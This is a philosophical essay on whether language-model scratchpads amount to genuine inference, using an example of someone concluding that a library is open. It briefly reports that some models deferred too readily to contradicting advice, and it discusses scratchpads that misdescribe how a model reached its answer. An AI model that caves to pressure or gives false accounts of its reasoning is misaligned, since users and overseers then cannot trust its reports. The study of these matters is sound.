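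Munroe's account explains how a sentence can settle a question without the person undertaking anything. But a sentence can feel right for bad reasons. For instance, people tend to find a statement more believable when they have heard it before. If the woman's sentence felt right only because she often says it, she judged that the library was open but didn't infer it from what day it was.

Carruthers would reject both accounts, because he thinks a silent sentence only ever expresses a judgement, which is itself unconscious. The corresponding question for a model is whether its hidden states contain anything like a judgement for the scratchpad to express.

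### Drawing a conclusion from premises

One belief can cause another without any inference. Suppose thinking about Monday reminds the woman of a friend who used to work at the library, and she finds herself believing that the library is open. Her belief about the day caused her belief about the library, but she didn't work anything out.

Boghossian therefore proposed the taking condition, under which a person who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. This fits the woman's use of "so" and makes sense of what she does next. She may decide that the library doesn't open every weekday, or keep this as a rule of thumb but decide that it doesn't apply to bank holidays. Either way, she is responding to her own grounds for the conclusion.

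It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it were a further belief, that if the library opens on weekdays and today is Monday, then the library is open, this belief would be another premise. She would then have to take all three premises to support the conclusion, which would require a fourth, and so on. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a story about a tortoise who accepts every premise Achilles offers him but never reaches the conclusion. Boghossian has suggested that taking is more like following a rule, but people often have to work out whether a rule applies to their case, and that looks like another inference.

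The condition may also demand too much. Boghossian himself discusses inferences that seem to involve no such state. Someone who knows that it rained overnight may immediately conclude that the streets are wet, without considering whether the first fact supports the second. An adult could at least consider this, but a small boy playing hide-and-seek who sees a girl's bicycle and infers where she is hiding may not even have the idea of one thing supporting another. Most people probably think about library opening hours in this quick way.

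Hlobil argues in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* that philosophers shouldn't judge theories of inference by whether they meet the taking condition. He thinks a theory should instead explain what is wrong with saying, "Today is Monday, so the library is open, but that's a bad inference." Someone who rejects this inference could still believe that the library is open for another reason, such as seeing the lights on, but she can't sensibly infer it from the day of the week. This constraint explains much of the taking condition's appeal and is easier to test, because it concerns what people do when they reject an inference rather than what was in their minds when they made it.

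The woman may also have just been trying out the idea. Boghossian originally defined inferring as judging that the conclusion is true because one takes the premises to support it. Wright (2012) objects that people also infer things from suppositions, and even from claims they think are false, to see what follows. If he is right, "so the library is open" could be an inference without being a judgement or a commitment. Scratchpads contain many ideas that the model soon drops, so tests for judgement or commitment would miss any inferences among them.

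### Whether people do their inner speech

Person-level inference is something the whole person does. If inner speech is not something people do, it is hard to see how it could be a way for them to infer anything.

Gregory (2020), in *Are Inner Speech Utterances Actions?*, argues that most inner speech is not an action. He accepts that someone who decides to say "Grass is green" silently, and then says it, has performed an action. His argument is about the unplanned remarks that make up most of a person's inner monologue. In his example, somebody walking through a park in late winter notices green leaves and silently says "Spring's starting".

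Gregory applies three tests that philosophers have used to decide whether something is an action. One, from Donald Davidson, is whether the person did it for a reason. If the walker had said "Spring's starting" to a friend, he could easily explain why. If someone asks why he said it to himself, he might reply that he wanted to draw his own attention to the fact, but Gregory thinks he would be making this up and that it would be more honest to say he doesn't know.

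Another test, from Harry Frankfurt, is whether the person can guide what is happening. Someone opening a door that sticks can push harder, but nobody guides their pupils as they widen in the dark. Gregory thinks people feel that they are guiding their words when they speak aloud, but not during ordinary inner speech. His last test is whether people can try to do it, since anyone who can try can also fail. He says people never trip over their words in their inner monologue or find they have said something they didn't quite mean.

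Oppenheim and Dell found that people make slips when they silently recite tongue-twisters. Those people were reciting on purpose, so Gregory can treat them as an exception, like the person who decides to say "Grass is green". But it then matters how large the exception is. Someone who silently says "five" when she means to carry four has also made a slip, and arithmetic is a common use of inner speech.

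In *Action and Reaction*, Frankfort (2022) thinks the exception is large. He agrees with Gregory about the remark in the park, but not about the inner speech people use to make decisions. In his example, a man who doesn't want to get wet silently asks himself whether it looks like rain, thinks it might, and decides to take an umbrella. The man says each sentence to help him decide whether to take the umbrella, so he has a reason for saying it.

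Frankfort borrows Alfred Mele's example of Gail, who is trying to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". She can't choose to think of "goat", because to choose it she would already have to be thinking of it. But when she runs out of mammals, she can turn to fish, which gives her "guppy", and then to insects, which gives her "gnat". So thinking of "goat" happens to her, but getting herself to think of seven animals is something she does. Frankfort thinks people use silent sentences to do such things, as they might raise an arm to attract a waiter.

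Munroe, in *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language*, gives a reason to doubt this. People can plan what they will say aloud by first saying it silently, and can correct themselves by comparing what they hear with what they planned. They can't do this with inner speech, because there is no "inner-inner speech" in which to plan it. Frankfort answers that people control an action if they control the larger activity it belongs to. A man signaling a waiter doesn't form a separate intention to raise his arm, and if every part of an action needed its own intention, nobody could begin to act.

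This answer works well for silent questions but less well for conclusions. "The library is open" may just come to the woman, as "goat" comes to Gail. Frankfort can still say that reaching a conclusion is something the woman does, because she set out to answer a question and could have kept going if the answer seemed wrong. In the library example she does keep going, so withdrawing the conclusion may be better evidence of her agency than reaching it was.

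The model's scratchpad looks more like the decision about the umbrella than the remark in the park, because every sentence helps to answer the user's question. But Gregory points out that automatic inner speech is usually relevant too, since it responds to what people are attending to and worrying about. A change of tactics, like Gail's switch from mammals to fish, would be better evidence of a purpose. Patrick Butlin proposes a similar test for agency: a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner (2026), who describe this test in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think that many systems built around language models arguably pass it.

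Passing Butlin's test doesn't mean that a model has its own reasons for what it writes. Reinforcement learning may explain why models write "Wait" so often, just as evolution explains why people blink when something flies at them, but people don't usually blink for a reason.

### Inference without commitment or taking

Animals and small children seem to work things out, and adults often do so without noticing. Some philosophers therefore look for a kind of inference that doesn't require the thinker to consider her reasons.

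Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose that the core of inference is what they call a bare inferential transition. This is a step between mental representations that are built up from parts, as sentences are, and a rule built into the mind guides the step. An example of such a rule is:

If *P*, then *Q*. *P*. Therefore *Q*.

The rule works for any *P* and *Q*, whatever they are about, unlike an association such as the habit of completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a mind with such a rule already takes the premises to support the conclusion, at least implicitly. This would avoid Carroll's regress, because the rule is part of how the mind works and not another premise. They think explicitly taking something to be a reason requires more.

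Buckner has defended an even less demanding account, meant to cover animals without language. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can infer what to do by judging how similar one situation is to another, using something like a mental map. It can rely on rules of thumb that work in its surroundings, and it doesn't need logic or anything like sentences.

Each account suits a different part of the library example. The woman's first conclusion follows a general rule, so it could be a bare inferential transition. Her withdrawal of that conclusion is harder to explain this way. In strict logic, adding the fact that today is a bank holiday can't undo a valid conclusion, so she would have to reject one of her premises, and the rule gives her no reason to. Similarity might give her one, because for someone who wants to use a library, a bank holiday is more like a Sunday than an ordinary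 Monday.

Even if a model passes these tests, the inference might belong only to part of the system. Bare inferential transitions are subpersonal, so finding one in a model wouldn't show that the model as a whole inferred anything. But people's quick inferences may be like this too, and we still say that the woman herself concluded that the streets were wet. Perhaps the inference is hers because of what she can do with it afterwards. She can use the conclusion in whatever she is doing, say what it was based on, and drop it if she learns that the rain missed her street. If so, commitment and taking matter as abilities, even if she uses neither when she draws the conclusion.

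### What would count as evidence in a model

To find out whether a model is committed to a conclusion, researchers would look at what it does after reaching it. If the model writes that the library is open, it should rely on this in later steps unless it withdraws the claim. If it writes "Wait, it's a bank holiday" and then tells the user that she has until five o'clock to return the book, it is still relying on the claim it appeared to withdraw. A committed thinker should also change her mind for good reasons and not just because somebody objects.

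Models from 2024 and early 2025 did badly on this last point, though newer models may do better. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues had models including GPT-4o and o1-preview answer a question, gave them advice from another model and let them answer again. The models were more likely to keep their first answer if they could see it, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. We wouldn't expect either tendency in someone who is committed to a conclusion because of the reasons for it.

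Munroe's account requires a signal inside the model that reflects how likely a sentence is to be true and affects whether the model goes on thinking. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that the three usual ways of measuring a model's confidence are all unreliable. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is, but its reply depends partly on chance. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer, but the count depends on the temperature setting. They can also look at the probabilities of the tokens, but the probability of the word "open" isn't the model's confidence that the library is open, since the model could have expressed the same idea in other words.

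In 2025, Anqi Zhang and colleagues looked for confidence in models that write long scratchpads by training a simple program to predict from a model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer was correct. The predictions were accurate enough that stopping the model when the program rated an answer as very likely correct cut token use by 24% without making the final answers worse. So the hidden states contained information about which answers were right, but the models often kept writing anyway. Munroe's feeling of rightness is supposed to end the inquiry, and this signal apparently didn't do so reliably. Researchers could test this further by strengthening or weakening the signal and checking whether the model stops sooner or writes "Wait" more often.

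Taking is better tested with symbols or invented words, which have no useful associations, than with familiar words. If changing "Monday" to "Sunday" stopped the model from concluding that the library is open, this would show that the conclusion depends on the day, but an association between Sundays and closed libraries would produce the same result.

Millière and Buckner describe an experiment of this kind by Yiwei Wu and colleagues, who trained a model on short programs in which one symbol gets its value from another. For example, if *a* is 7, *b* is *a* and *c* is *b*, then *c* is 7. The model relied on shortcuts at first but later developed a general method for following such chains that worked whatever the symbols and numbers were. Millière and Buckner consider this a clear case of following a procedure that doesn't depend on the subject matter, but they leave open whether it is a bare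 inferential transition.

That model was trained only on such programs. In ordinary language models, other researchers have found parts that handle syllogisms in a similarly general way, but the models' knowledge of the world can override these parts when the two conflict. This is some evidence for implicit taking, at least when the conclusion is believable, but it doesn't show that a model represents the premises as reasons. Hlobil's example suggests a test that comes closer to showing this. Researchers could make a model write that its premises don't support its conclusion, then see whether it still uses the conclusion in a task where it has no other grounds for it.

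### "People make up their reasons too"

Some people who think that models reason point out that humans confabulate. For example, shoppers who chose between identical stockings gave reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. They argue that if a scratchpad misdescribes how a model reached its answer, this only makes the model more like a person, and that models therefore reason as people do.

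The comparison with people shows that a false explanation doesn't prove there was no reasoning, since otherwise people wouldn't reason much either. But it doesn't show that models do reason. The shoppers may have picked the stockings on the right without any reasoning and invented their reasons afterward. People can make up an explanation whether or not they reasoned, so a made-up explanation isn't evidence either way.

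The argument leaves out the other evidence that people reason. People solve unfamiliar problems and change their conclusions when someone corrects a premise, and some can still do both after a stroke has destroyed most of their language. The corresponding evidence for models comes from experiments on their hidden states. In one, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. The strength of this evidence does not depend on whether models confabulate.

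It also leaves out how inventing a reason affects people afterward. In a 2014 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people who had given reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen tended to prefer that face later. A false account of a choice can therefore lead to a real preference. In a model, an invented reason can influence the rest of the conversation because it stays in the text, but it normally has no effect on later conversations.

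A more promising version of the argument appeals to mistakes in the reasoning itself. People are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable. Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in language models, and that the models were less confident about the problems that people took longer to solve. Shared mistakes are some evidence of a shared way of thinking. They would be stronger evidence in an animal, because language models learn from text by people who make these mistakes, and may have picked up the mistakes without the way of thinking behind them.

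### "The text is only output"

A scratchpad is output from a program that predicts the next word, but this doesn't show that nobody is reasoning, though sceptics sometimes argue that it does. When someone dictates a proof, her words are the output of her brain and vocal cords, and she may still be reasoning. The scratchpad is also input, because the model reads it as it continues.

A sceptic who objects that the model only predicts words is committing what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, but this doesn't explain how the model does it, and predicting some tokens may require following an argument. Similarly, natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but animals do more than reproduce. Most models also undergo later training that rewards other things, such as correct answers.

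The sceptic is right that the text alone isn't enough. Someone could type the library argument into a document that no program reads, and it would contain the same "so" and "wait". To know whether there was an inference, we need to know what produced the words and what they affected, and the argument leaves out both.

It also conflates two claims, that there is no reasoning and that there is nobody to do it. Someone could accept that a model makes bare inferential transitions and still reasonably deny that they belong to anyone, but that denial needs an argument about the owner rather than the text.

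### Whose inference it would be

Buckner doubts that a language model on its own is a suitable owner of an inference, because it blends many people's views and has no lasting memories or goals. Companies use hidden instructions to make their chatbots more consistent, but changing the instructions can give the same model a different personality and apparently different motives. They also let models read longer texts, hoping that a stable character will emerge from what the model has already said. Buckner suspects that these measures hide the problem without solving it.

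Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view. As Millière and Buckner explain it, they start from the fact that people constantly say that a chatbot answered a question, and mean it literally. People are generally good at recognising when somebody has answered a question, so there is some reason to think they are right about chatbots. They add that answering a question makes sense only as the act of someone with beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever conclude that whatever justifies saying that a chatbot answers questions also justifies saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

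If they are right, the conclusion about the library belongs to somebody. But people learned to recognise answers in conversations with each other, where nearly everything that sounded like an answer came from someone with beliefs. Their skill may be less reliable with a machine trained on millions of human answers. And because answering is linked to believing, finding that a model had no stable beliefs would be a reason to stop saying that it literally answers questions.

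So far, researchers haven't found a reliable way to identify beliefs in a model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested programs meant to detect from a model's hidden states whether it took a statement to be true. The programs did worse than chance on the negations of the statements used in training. This shows that the method was bad, and the models may still have had beliefs. But it means that Cappelen and Dever's case still rests mainly on how models behave in conversation.

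It is also unclear what would own the inference. The weights are a poor candidate because they may be in use in thousands of conversations at once, and the model may be writing that the library is open in some and closed in others. A single conversation is a better candidate, since it contains the premises, the conclusion and the withdrawal. Zakharova would object that only the text connects the conversation's successive steps.

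How much this matters depends on which account of inference is right. If inferring means taking the premises to support the conclusion, the owner has to last only from "today is Monday" to "so the library is open", and even a short conversation lasts that long. If inferring means making a commitment, the owner must still be there when it is time to act on it. When the woman resolves to ring the library in the morning, nobody else can keep that resolution for her. She has to make the call herself or at least arrange it. An agent built on a language model could save a note to itself and make the call the next day, but a different model could read the same note and make the same call.
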